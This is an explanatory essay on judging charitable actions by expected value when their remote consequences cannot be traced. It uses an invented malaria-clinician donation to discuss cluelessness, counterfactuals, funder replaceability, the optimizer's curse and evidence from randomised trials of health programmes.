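# Judging actions by expected value when their full consequences cannot be traced

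## Acting when most consequences cannot be traced

Expected value is a measure for comparing actions whose results are uncertain. It weights how good or bad each possible result would be by its probability. Suppose, using figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, that a charity asks a donor for $30,000 to employ a clinician for a year in a district where malaria is common. The clinician will treat 2,000 malaria patients, 100 of them severe cases. Someone else would have treated half of the severe cases just as well. For the other 50, the clinician's care lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10%. About five of those 50 patients would then die instead of about ten, so the donation averts about five deaths, at about $6,000 each.

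Nobody can trace everything that will happen because the five survivors live. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes how far the effects of even a trivial act reach. Helping an old woman across a road delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. A delay of seconds on the day a couple conceives a child is enough to change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then among the consequences of helping the woman. Saving a life has the same kind of effects on a larger scale. The donor cannot see most of what the donation will cause over all time, and some of it may matter more than the five lives. The donor must still either send the money or keep it, and keeping it doesn't avoid the problem, because five deaths also have consequences that nobody can trace.

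### Expected value

Savulescu and Wilkinson (2019), in *Consequentialism and the Law in Medicine*, set out the method in a form that fits a clinic. The person choosing lists the available actions, doing nothing included, and the possible outcomes of each. Every outcome gets a value and a probability. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up:

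EV(A) = V(O₁) × P(O₁ given A) + V(O₂) × P(O₂ given A) + …

Here A is the action and O₁, O₂ and so on are its possible outcomes. The recommended action is the one with the highest total. Savulescu and Wilkinson want the probabilities to come from the best evidence available, as in any evidence-based medicine. Deciding how good each outcome is, however, takes an ethical judgement.

For each of the donor's 50 patients, let survival have a value of 1 and death a value of 0. With the clinician, the expected value is (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9. Without the clinician, it is (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.8. The clinician therefore adds 0.1 per patient, or an expected 5 additional survivors among the 50.

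Each patient either lives or dies, so an expected value of nine-tenths of a life is never the actual result for one patient. Feldman (2006) points out in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that the name "expected value" is slightly misleading, because the number need not be an amount that anyone expects to see. An expected value of five deaths averted is the average over many years with the same risks, and in a particular year the clinician might avert two or nine.

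The usual defence in decision theory of multiplying values by probabilities and adding the results, rather than combining them in some other way, starts from principles about choice that each look modest. Several appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. One is the sure-thing principle, which says that if you ought to choose an option supposing that it rains, and also supposing that it does not, and you have no influence on the weather, then you ought to choose it. Given enough principles of this kind, a theorem shows that there are numbers, called utilities, such that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility.

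The theorem does not determine what the numbers measure. A donor who would rather save four people for certain than take an even chance of saving ten or none can satisfy all the principles if the tenth life adds less utility than the first. The sums here further assume that averting ten deaths is exactly twice as good as averting five, which is natural when the lives belong to different people and matter equally.

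### Best in fact and best in expectation

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published an influential case. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry assigns illustrative values of +100 to a complete cure, +90 to partial relief and −100 to John's death. It treats the relief from drug A as certain and gives B and C equal chances of being the cure.

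| Drug | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | partial relief (+90), certain | 90 |
| B | cure (+100) or death (−100), 50% each | 0 |
| C | cure (+100) or death (−100), 50% each | 0 |

Either B or C is in fact the best drug, depending on which is the cure. A has the highest expected value, and almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe it, even though she knows it is not in fact the best drug. The case is also a counterexample to the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to turn out best. B has a 50% chance of being the best drug and A has none, so the rule would have Jill risk John's life to improve his skin from 90 to 100. On these numbers, B would need a better than 95% chance of being the cure for its expected value to exceed A's.

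A minority disagrees. Mason (2013) notes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* that Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure in 1986, held that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would actually be best. Mason rejects this view but concedes that an example alone will not persuade someone who holds it. Part of the trouble is that people use the word "right" for different purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug cures, she may say that B would have been the right drug for John, and treat the next patient better. John may say that she did the right thing in giving him A. Both remarks make sense. But only a standard that takes her uncertainty into account could have helped Jill choose at the time, because she had no way to follow the advice "prescribe the drug that cures".

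Jill's 50% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Credences can be unreasonable. A doctor who is 99% confident in drug B because she likes the packaging will calculate an expected value of 98 for it and prescribe it over A, with no error in her arithmetic. Many philosophers therefore judge a choice by the probabilities that the person's evidence supports, rather than the ones she holds. Likewise, the donor needs better evidence than a hopeful brochure for the estimated fall in risk from 20% to 10%.

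### The doctor and Hitler's ancestor

The outcome of a decision may also come centuries later. For example, a doctor might save the life of a pregnant woman whose descendants, many generations later, include Adolf Hitler. This case is adapted from one in James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which argues that our ignorance of remote effects is a serious objection to judging actions by their consequences alone.

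The case shows that an action can be the best choice on the evidence and still lead to catastrophe. Hitler would not have been born if the woman had died, but this does not show that the doctor decided badly, because nothing known at the time set her apart from any other patient. If the chance that her descendants might include a tyrant were a reason to let her die, it would be an equally good reason to let every pregnant patient die. We would blame Jill for prescribing drug B even if it happened to cure John, and by the same standard we should not blame this doctor for bad luck.

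A popular version of the worry is that a patient you save might become the next Hitler. *Cluelessness*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, answers that the chance is too small to affect the expected value much, and that the patient might equally become the next Norman Borlaug, the agronomist it credits with saving hundreds of millions of lives. To illustrate with invented figures, if saving the patient carried a one-in-a-billion chance of causing ten million deaths, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 1 to 0.99.

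This answer works well for the patient but less well for her descendants. After twenty generations there may be very many of them, and the chance that one does enormous harm is no longer tiny. The doctor's decision is still defensible over that span because, if the woman had died, other people would have been born in place of her descendants, and the doctor had no reason to think they would behave any better.

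Hitler's crimes still matter to how well things went. Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, separates two questions that are easy to confuse in this case: how good or bad the world became, and whether a person acted rightly. Consequences that nobody could foresee count only toward the first, because an account of right action must be limited to things for which the person could reasonably be responsible.

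### Comparing two options

Feldman argues that moving from actual to expected value makes the donor's task harder. He returns to Jackson's doctor, Jill, and observes that a real Jill would have far more than three options. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and doses and combinations take the count into the millions. He defines a "possible outcome" as a complete way the world might go after she writes the prescription. To apply the formula literally, Jill would have to list every possible outcome of every option and give each a value and a probability, which no one could do for even a single drug.

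Greaves replies that choosing between two actions requires only the difference between their expected values, not the total for either. If the expected value of funding the clinician is C + F and that of not funding is C + N, where C covers everything the decision leaves unchanged, such as past events and the weather on distant planets, then the difference is F − N. C cancels out, however large it is and however little the donor knows about it. The donor needs to know only whether the donation makes the century go better or worse in expectation, and by how much, not how well the century will go overall.

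The reply answers only part of Feldman's complaint. Comparing two options can show which is better, but not that either is the best of several million. The donor can conclude only that funding the clinician is better than keeping the money, or better than funding some other charity with a comparable estimate.

Every such comparison depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. This is easy to overlook. Fifty of the clinician's 100 severe cases would have had equally good care anyway. If the donor credited the clinician with all 100, the same ten-percentage-point fall in risk would give ten deaths averted at $3,000 each, and the donation would look twice as effective as it is.

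Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a deeper problem about counterfactuals for anyone who wants to compare complete histories. An action that nobody performs has at most the consequences that it would have had, and there may be no truth about exactly what those are. Suppose that you helped an old woman across the street and could have gone to the pub instead. Hájek thinks it is not true that you would have entered the pub 17 milliseconds after a given second, and not true that you would have entered it 18 milliseconds after. Yet so small a difference might change which children people later conceive, and so the rest of history.

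One repair he considers is to read consequences in terms of probabilities, which suits the donor's problem well. She can do the sum using a 20% risk of death for each of the 50 patients. She does not have to say which ten would have died without the clinician, or suppose that there is a fact about it.

### Four kinds of unknown

The difference in expected value between two options comes from their foreseeable effects, meaning those we have reason to think more likely under one option than under the other. Greaves points out that such an effect may be very unlikely whatever we do. If an injection kills one patient in 100,000, death is a foreseeable effect of giving it, although each patient will almost certainly survive.

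A foreseeable effect can also be indirect, meaning it comes about through the action's first results. For example, a mother who recovers from malaria goes back to work and can keep paying school fees. The donor has reason to expect some of this, even without knowing which children will stay in school. Other indirect effects are much harder to judge, and there is much else the donor doesn't know. This ignorance takes four forms.

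Some harms are too rare for anyone to have observed. If a new malaria drug kills one patient in 50,000, the clinician's 2,000 patients will probably include no such death, and the year's records will look the same as if the drug killed no one. The donor can imagine this harm and could include it in the expected-value calculation, but has no count of past cases from which to estimate its probability.

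Some effects could go either way simply because they are so remote. One of the survivors may have a great-grandchild who starts a war or prevents one, and so may the people who would have lived if that survivor had died. The donor can imagine the donation leading to disaster, but it is equally plausible that refusing would, and no evidence favours either possibility.

For some indirect effects, the donor has evidence on both sides. In Greaves's main example, which is close to the donor's own case, preventing children's deaths from malaria affects the size of the population, partly because the children grow up and have children, and partly because parents may change how many children they have when fewer die. Serious people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad overall. Their arguments differ in kind, so the donor cannot simply match each one with an equal and opposite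 argument and cancel them, and it is unclear how to weigh one side against the other. The effect of the population change could be larger than the benefit to the children the programme saves.

Finally, there are harms that nobody has conceived of. Philosophers call this unawareness. The possibility may never have occurred to the donor, or people may not yet have the concepts to describe it. The donor can include a rare side effect in the calculation, even if the number assigned to it is a guess, but an outcome that no one has imagined gets neither a value nor a probability.

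## Estimating what a funded malaria clinician achieves

The donor arrives at $6,000 per death averted by multiplying four quantities and dividing by the cost:

value per dollar = (patients treated × share not otherwise treated × fall in risk of death × value of a death averted) ÷ cost

If each death averted has a value of 1, the clinician's figures are (100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1) ÷ $30,000. Only the 100 severe cases count as patients treated, because in this invented example the clinician averts no deaths among the other 1,900.

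### How each input moves the answer

Several of these numbers would be guesses in practice. The table halves each input in turn and leaves the others alone.

| Input halved | New value | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 | $6,000 |
| Severe cases treated | 50 | 2.5 | $12,000 |
| Share not otherwise treated | 25% | 2.5 | $12,000 |
| Fall in risk of death | 5 points | 2.5 | $12,000 |
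| Value of a death averted | 0.5 | 5 | $6,000, for half the value |
| Cost | $15,000 | 5 | $3,000 |

Errors in the same direction compound. If the number of cases, the share not otherwise treated and the fall in risk are each half what the donor assumed, the clinician averts 0.6 deaths a year, at $48,000 per death averted.

The fall in risk needs particular care because it is the difference between two other numbers. Even if the clinician's patients do have a 10% risk of death, there is no benefit if their risk without the clinician would also have been 10%, rather than 20%.

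Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when two inputs rise and fall together. Suppose the charity is equally likely to send the clinician to either of two districts. In the remote one, 80% of severe cases have no other good care, and the clinician lowers those patients' risk of death by 15 percentage points. In the one near a hospital, the figures are 20% and 5 points. The averages are still 50% and 10 points, and multiplying them gives five deaths averted. But the remote posting would avert 12 deaths and the other would avert one, so the expected number is 6.5.

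A similar mistake is to average the possible costs per death averted instead of the possible numbers of deaths averted. A $30,000 post that is equally likely to avert two deaths or eight averts five on average, so a donor who funded many such posts would pay $6,000 per death averted. The cost per death averted is $15,000 if a post averts two deaths and $3,750 if it averts eight. Averaging those two figures gives $9,375, which overstates what the donor would pay.

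Leaving out the milder cases may make the estimate too low. If half of the 1,900 had no other care, and treatment lowered their risk of death by only one in a thousand, the clinician would avert nearly one more death a year.

The donor doesn't need to put a value on averting a death when she compares two ways of saving similar patients, but she does when she compares the clinician with, say, cataract surgery. A common approach is to count the years of life gained. If averting a young child's death adds 50 years of life, then $6,000 per death averted is $120 per year of life.

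### Evidence on the fall in risk

The best evidence on how much a treatment lowers the risk of death comes from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. *Artesunate versus quinine in the treatment of severe falciparum malaria* (Dondorp, Fanello and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of AQUAMAT, a trial of two injectable drugs in African children. Quinine was the established treatment. Artesunate had already reduced deaths in Asia, but most of the trial patients there were adults, and doctors were unsure whether African children would benefit as much.

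Between October 2005 and July 2010, physicians at 11 centres in nine African countries enrolled 5,425 children under 15 who had a positive rapid test for malaria and, in the physician's opinion, severe disease. For each child, the physician opened the next in a series of sealed envelopes, which held the number of a box containing one drug or the other. Staff knew which drug a child was getting, because the two preparations differ too much to disguise. Their knowing matters less when the outcome is death than when it is something a doctor has to judge.

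In hospital, 230 of the 2,712 children assigned to artesunate died (8.5%), compared with 297 of the 2,713 assigned to quinine (10.9%). Dondorp and colleagues calculate that treating 41 children with artesunate instead of quinine prevents one death. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how much chance could have affected the result, runs from 25 to 112 children. The researchers found no serious harm they could attribute to either drug, although doctors later linked artesunate to delayed anaemia.

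If the donor's clinician did nothing except give artesunate to 50 patients who would otherwise have had quinine, the trial's result implies that the clinician would avert about 1.2 deaths, at roughly $25,000 each. The confidence interval for that cost runs from $15,000 to $67,000.

That would be the wrong comparison for most clinics. It could understate the clinician's effect, because every child in the trial was in hospital and received an effective drug, whereas some of the clinician's patients might otherwise have had poor care or none. It could also overstate the effect, because artesunate has since replaced quinine as the first-line drug, as *A Phase I trial of Non-invasive Ventilation and seizure prophylaxis with levetiracetam* notes. Patients who reach another clinic may well get artesunate there, and then the clinician adds nothing by prescribing it.

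The result also depends on where the patients live and how ill they are. Dondorp and colleagues cite pooled trials in Asia in which artesunate lowered the death rate from 23.1% to 14.2%, preventing one death for every 11 patients, compared with one in 41 in Africa. A donor who applied the Asian figure to African children would have overstated the benefit more than threefold. The African children had a lower initial risk, and many had some immunity from earlier infections. Some probably did not have severe malaria. Doctors in Africa tend to overdiagnose it in children and miss bacterial infections of the blood, because in some places a large share of all children carry the parasite whether or not it is making them ill. A few of the clinician's 100 "severe cases" would therefore have a different illness.

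The donor's invented 10% risk of death with the clinician is realistic. *SEVUparin as a potential Adjunctive Treatment in children with severe malaria* reports a death rate of about 10% for hospital patients outside trials, and adds that none of 33 trials of supportive treatments since 1980 has shown a benefit. So a skilled clinician probably could not lower the death rate far below 10%. The estimate depends just as heavily on the 20% risk without the clinician, which is much harder to check because no one would run a trial that left severely ill children untreated.

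### Trials of health workers in Uganda

Researchers can avoid estimating the inputs separately if they add a health worker to some villages and not others, then compare how many children die. Björkman Nyqvist, Guariso and colleagues did this in Uganda with two non-governmental organisations (NGOs), Living Goods and BRAC (*Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile*, 2019). The NGOs trained local women to visit homes, give basic medical advice and refer serious cases to a health centre. The women earned their income by selling medicines, bed nets, soap and other goods at a discount.

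The researchers randomly chose 115 of the study's 214 villages to receive the programme. After three years, the death rate among children under five was 27% lower in those villages than in the others. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry gives a confidence interval equivalent to a reduction of 7% to 42%. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues estimate the cost at $68 per year of life saved. If each death averted saves 50 years of life, that is $3,400 per death averted, a little over half the figure for the invented clinician.

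The NGOs then expanded the programme, and researchers tested it again. J-PAL's *Scaling Up an Entrepreneurial Model of Community Health Delivery in Uganda* describes a trial that randomly assigned 250 villages to the programme and 250 to a comparison group. Awor, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Community Health Provision at Scale*, report that the two NGOs worked in different regions and that a review halfway through found only small improvements. One NGO then made major changes, and by the end of the trial child deaths in its villages had fallen by 28%. The other made minor changes and had no significant fall.

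The changes may not explain the difference in results, because nobody assigned them at random and the regions may have differed in other ways. Awor and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such programmes can keep working at scale if managers adapt them to the evidence. The second programme may also have saved some lives, even though it showed no significant fall in deaths. A donor who cannot tell in advance which kind of programme she is funding could simply give each result equal weight. If she counts the second as zero, the expected fall in child deaths is 14%, half the figure from the first trial alone.

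Estimates that aren't based on measured health outcomes are even riskier. In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tested a campaign that encouraged Ugandans to press their local health centres for better service. Staff behaved slightly better, but people used the centres no more than before and their health did not improve. A donor who had multiplied the change in staff behaviour by an assumed health benefit would have credited the campaign with saving lives it did not save.

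### GiveWell's figures

GiveWell (2026), a nonprofit that researches charities for donors, makes similar estimates for programmes that prevent malaria. Over nineteen years it has directed more than $1 billion to such programmes, and it expects the money to save more than 235,000 lives, at roughly $4,250 per life. Most of the money went to insecticide-treated bed nets and to seasonal malaria chemoprevention, preventive medicine given to young children in the months when malaria spreads most.

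GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) includes a 2024 estimate of $3,000 per life saved by seasonal medicine in Nigeria. The estimate's inputs closely match the donor's. A month's treatment costs $1.37 per child and the average child gets 4.4 monthly treatments, so a season costs about $6 and $3,000 pays for about 500 children. GiveWell estimates that 70% of malaria deaths fall in the high season and that the medicine prevents 46% of those. Without any other adjustment, saving one child in 500 would require a malaria death rate of about six per 1,000 children a year. GiveWell does make other adjustments, including one for fungibility, the possibility that a donation partly replaces money that other funders would have spent on the same programme.

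The invented clinician, at $6,000, looks somewhat worse than GiveWell's average and twice as expensive as the medicine in Nigeria. Neither gap is large compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. If the clinician's patients had a 30% risk of death without treatment instead of 20%, the cost would fall to $3,000, matching the medicine.

### What the clinician and the money would have done otherwise

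The 50% share in the estimate accounts only for the care that patients would have received from someone else. It leaves out what the clinician would otherwise have done that year and the possibility that another funder would have paid for the post.

In a poor district, the person best qualified for a charity's job may already be treating patients for the government. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020) studied this situation in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*. A large NGO planned to recruit part-time health workers in rural Uganda, where the government had recently begun recruiting unpaid volunteers for much the same job. In 2010, the NGO entered 66 villages chosen at random from 127, and surveyors returned at the end of 2012.

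In villages with no government health worker, the NGO raised the share of households receiving care from a health worker by 31 percentage points and cut infant deaths by 84 per 1,000 births, from about 117. But even in these villages, the local school was five percentage points less likely to have opened in the past week, probably because some teachers had taken part-time work with the NGO.

In villages that already had a government worker, the NGO hired that worker about half the time. Across all of these villages, the NGO's hiring reduced the share of households getting care from any health worker by 14 percentage points, or 23%.

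Deserranno and colleagues suggest that this happened because the NGO's workers earned commissions on household goods but nothing for medical care. Other surveys suggest that these workers spent three to five hours a week on free health services, compared with about ten for government volunteers. Child deaths fell in Björkman Nyqvist's trial, where the women also earned commissions on sales, so a good average result for a programme does not guarantee a good result in a village that already has a health worker.

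The results for infant deaths are less certain. Infant deaths rose by 64 per 1,000 births where the NGO hired the government's worker and fell by 39 where it hired a second person. The NGO entered randomly chosen villages, but its hiring within them was not random. The villages that lost their government worker were smaller, for instance, and may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Deserranno and colleagues therefore treat this comparison as descriptive.

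*The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), the published version of the study, stresses that the effect depends on how many skilled people live nearby. Where there are enough, the NGO tends to hire a second person and adds to what the government provides. In *NGOs v Governments*, Costa quotes Deserranno's practical conclusion that NGOs entering places where skilled labour is scarce should invest more in training people.

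The donor can estimate this effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the clinician leaves a government post that then stays empty, and would have averted four deaths a year there. The expected loss is two deaths, so the donation averts a net three deaths, at $10,000 each. Before giving, the donor could ask the charity where its last few recruits had worked and whether anyone had replaced them.

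Other funders complicate the estimate in the same way. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone else would have paid for the clinician. The donation still has value in that case, because it leaves the other funder with $30,000 to spend elsewhere. If that money would avert three deaths, the donor's gift averts (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 3) = 4.2 deaths in expectation, at about $7,100 each. Being replaceable reduces the gift's expected value less when the other funder has better alternatives.

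The chance that another funder will step in can change within a year. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* lists a shortfall of about $200 million for bed nets that one charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, planned to distribute in 2026. GiveWell recently arranged a single grant larger than that, $276 million, for the same charity to buy and distribute about 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, is paying $212 million of it. Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion but described the increase as a one-off, so a donor who assumed that such a funder would fill every gap next year could easily be wrong.

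Governments can also withdraw funding. The United States cut its foreign health aid in 2025, and GiveWell reported that that year's cuts to foreign aid had disrupted malaria prevention, including seasonal medicine. Health workers can give that medicine only during part of the year, so a delay can mean missing a whole season.

Cuts of this kind affect several of the donor's inputs at once. If nearby clinics close and the share of severe cases with no other good care rises from 50% to 75%, the clinician averts 7.5 deaths, at $4,000 each. But the clinician may have depended on drugs and tests that the same aid paid for. If shortages also halve the fall in risk, the clinician averts 3.75 deaths, at $8,000 each. The cuts may also leave health workers without jobs, so the charity would be less likely to take one away from a working clinic. An estimate from 2024 could therefore be too high or too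 low by 2026, even if every number in it was right at the time.

### When a small gift pays for nothing or for a whole post

Bed nets cost about $3 each, based on the grant for the Congo, so a little more money buys a few more nets. A clinician's post can't be funded in such small steps. If the charity hires nobody until it has $30,000, a gift of $3,000 may change nothing, or it may bring the total to $30,000 and add an entire post.

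Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity evaluators tend to overlook this. Evaluators divide a programme's past benefits by its past costs and assume that the next dollar will do about as well. This method works for bed nets but not for what Côté and Steuwer call lumpy benefits, which appear only once an effort reaches a certain size. In their example, a farmer cannot lift a rock alone but can with her wife. If she judged workers by what one can do alone, she would conclude that they are useless and never hire any.

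They are mainly concerned with social change. A family that gives up a harmful custom alone may suffer badly for it, but will suffer little if enough other families have already given it up. They cite footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. A campaign could therefore look worthless for years by the usual measure and then suddenly succeed.

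The expected value of the donor's $3,000 gift depends on what she knows about the other donors. Suppose she knows nothing about them, and the amount the charity still needs for its next post is equally likely to be any multiple of $3,000 up to $30,000. Her gift then has a one-in-ten chance of completing the post and averting five deaths. It averts an expected half a death, at a cost of $6,000 per death, the same as if the charity could fund a fraction of a post.

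If she learns more about the charity's funding, the average no longer applies. If the charity already has $27,000, her $3,000 averts five deaths at $600 each. If it has $15,000 and no other donors seem likely, her gift achieves nothing unless the charity returns it or spends it on something useful. It is therefore sensible to ask the charity how much it still needs and what it will do with the money if it falls short.

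Lumpy funding also makes it easy to count the same lives several times. If ten donors give $3,000 each and the charity needed every dollar, each can truthfully say that the post would not exist without her gift. If each then claims all five deaths the clinician averted, together they claim 50. Côté and Steuwer discuss dividing the credit by the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Each donor comes last, and so completes the funding, in a tenth of the possible orders. Each therefore gets credit for half a death averted, and the shares add up to five.

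Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone has enough information to calculate such values for real aid programmes. They conclude that our best methods of ranking charities cannot distinguish between them as finely as we would like. A donor also needs to separate the credit she would receive from the effect of her choice. If nine people have already given and will not take their money back, her $3,000 determines whether the clinician goes to work, however the credit is divided.

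The opposite problem arises when the charity has already funded one clinician in the district and wants a second. If the first treats every severe case that would otherwise have gone without good care, a donor who funds the second will avert few deaths or none. The charity's average would still look respectable, at $12,000 per death averted across the two posts.

### Correcting an estimate for error

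Suppose the donor has allowed for all of this as well as she can, and has done the same for nine other charities. She picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is probably too high, even if nobody has been careless or dishonest.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of the same name. Any estimate contains some error, and the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Their simplest example has three projects, all truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard error, or typical error, of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

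The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose ten charities would each avert exactly three deaths for $30,000, and the donor's estimates have a standard error of two deaths. The highest of her ten estimates will average about six, so she would expect to pay $5,000 per death averted but actually pay $10,000. Choosing that charity loses her nothing, because all ten are equally good. But the inflated estimate could lead her to turn down an eleventh charity that reliably averts four deaths for the same amount.

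In a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected to donors who work out a rough expected value for each option and fund the one with the highest. This method doesn't penalize poorly supported estimates, so a charity the donors know little about can beat one they have studied closely. Karnofsky proposed combining each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected of such a charity before making the estimate.

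When the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the combined figure is:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = (prior standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior standard deviation)² + (standard error)²]

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 for a precise estimate, which barely moves, and near 0 for a very noisy one, which shrinks almost all the way to the prior.

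Suppose the donor expects, from experience of similar posts, that $30,000 usually averts about one death, with a standard deviation of 1. The charity estimates that it averts five, with a standard error of 2. Then w = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 1 + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 1.8 deaths averted. If the standard error were 1, w would be 0.5 and the adjusted estimate would be 3. The table gives these two results and a few variations.

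| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Estimate | Standard error | Adjusted estimate | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 | $16,700 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.4 | $8,800 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 1.04 | $28,900 |

The last row shows why Karnofsky distrusted spectacular claims. An estimate of 100 deaths averted with a standard error of 50 ends up below an estimate of five with a standard error of 2, because the less precise estimate hardly changes what the donor already believed.

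The other rows show how much the estimate depends on the prior, and reasonable donors could choose different priors. A prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 implies about a 16% chance that a post causes more deaths than it averts. That is not absurd, given what happened in the Ugandan villages that lost their government health worker. The same prior implies only about three chances in 100,000 that a post averts five deaths or more. If a few health programmes are many times better than the rest, a bell curve is the wrong shape for the prior, and the formula will shrink the estimates for the best programmes too far.

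Shrinking the estimates does not always change the decision. If all the donor's options share the same prior and standard error, their estimates fall but their order stays the same. Shrinking matters when some estimates are more reliable than others, or when the donor is comparing the best charity with a fixed alternative such as keeping the money.

She also needs to know what the estimate already includes. Coefficient Giving, comparing its methods with GiveWell's, describes GiveWell as generally more sceptical of the evidence. GiveWell explicitly marks results down, for example because a programme may work less well outside the place where researchers tested it. It also counts more side benefits, such as higher incomes later in life, which raise its estimates. In 2022 Coefficient Giving found that the same grants came out 18% more cost-effective under its own method than under GiveWell's.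 If the charity's estimate of five deaths averted already includes markdowns like GiveWell's, a donor who then applies the full formula counts some of the same doubts twice.

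## What death rates capture without tracing causes

The donor's estimate covers only one way her money can save a life, which is that the clinician treats a severe case of malaria and the patient becomes less likely to die of it. Her money can also affect deaths in many other ways. A mother who is no longer nursing a sick child may have time to get another child vaccinated. A patient may catch measles in the waiting room. Nobody could list all of these effects, let alone give each a probability, but researchers can measure their combined effect on deaths without knowing what they are.

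### How randomisation adds up effects

Suppose researchers chose 100 of 200 districts by lottery, posted a clinician to each, and counted deaths in all 200 for a year. The districts differ in rainfall, roads, wealth and much else that affects how many people die. Because a lottery decided where the clinicians went, none of these differences can favour one group except by luck. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out the logic in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*. Simplified, it is:

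difference in average outcomes = average effect of the treatment + chance imbalance in all other causes

If the researchers could repeat the lottery many times, the last term would average zero, whether or not anyone had identified the other causes. That would leave everything the clinicians changed in their districts. A child who dies of measles caught in the waiting room counts against them, and a vaccinated sibling who survives counts in their favour, even if no one ever connects either child with the clinic.

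In a single trial, the last term is not zero. Deaton and Cartwright stress that randomisation does not limit its size, although the term tends to shrink as the trial grows. The two groups must also stay comparable after the lottery. If officials sent their own doctors to the districts that lost, the trial would no longer compare having a clinician with having none.

The result is also only an average. A treatment that saves 15 people and kills 10 reduces deaths by five, the same as one that saves five and harms nobody. A trial cannot identify which patients were saved or killed by the treatment, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without it.

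### Why count every death

All-cause mortality is the number of deaths from any cause, so measuring it doesn't require knowing why each person died. The invented figures below show why a researcher might prefer it to a count of malaria deaths.

| Deaths among 10,000 children | Malaria | Other causes | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the treatment | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| With the treatment | 60 | 230 | 290 |

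The treatment averts 40 malaria deaths but causes 30 deaths of other kinds, so it averts ten deaths overall. If it caused 50 other deaths, it would kill more children than it saved, but the number of malaria deaths would be the same. Counting all deaths shows this difference, and no one has to guess why a child died at home with a fever.

The drawback is that death counts vary by chance. In a district where about 500 people die each year, chance alone typically moves the total by about 22 in either direction, so the donor could never find her five averted deaths in the district's records. Researchers need data from many districts, or on very many people, to detect an effect of that size.

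### A trial of posting doctors

*When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2021) describes a real experiment much like the imaginary one. Working with the Nigerian government, Okeke randomly divided 180 areas, each with about 7,000 people and a public health centre, into three groups. One group was to get a doctor for about a year. Another got an extra worker with the same level of training as the existing staff (mostly nurses, midwives and community health workers), and the third got no extra worker.

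The main outcome was death from any cause within a week of birth, among 9,126 children. Such deaths fell by about 20% in the areas assigned a doctor, but not measurably in those assigned the other kind of worker. The American Economic Association's summary of the version published in 2023 puts the reduction at 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, which would avert one or two newborn deaths a year in an area with 250 annual births. McManus, Richardson and colleagues reran the analysis and varied its methods in *A Replication of "When a Doctor Falls from the Sky"* (2023), and found that the results held up.

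Okeke could measure that the doctors saved lives without knowing how they did it. Some of the benefit probably came from better examinations and diagnoses. But the heads of the health centres also reported that the doctors had improved their colleagues' skills, which a donor who counted only the doctor's own patients would leave out. The experiment also suggests that the donor's clinician may save nobody if they are no more skilled than the staff already there.

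### Bed nets and child deaths

There is much more evidence for insecticide-treated bed nets. In *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) combined the results of randomised trials for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Their primary outcome was child deaths from all causes. In five trials with 200,833 participants, the death rate was 17% lower with treated nets than with no nets (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%). That is 5.6 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected.

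If the insecticide killed any children by poisoning during those trials, their deaths are already subtracted from the 5.6, as are deaths from any other side effect, including ones nobody suspected. The reviewers also found that nets cut episodes of severe malaria by 44%, a larger percentage fall than in deaths, as one would expect where children also die of many other causes.

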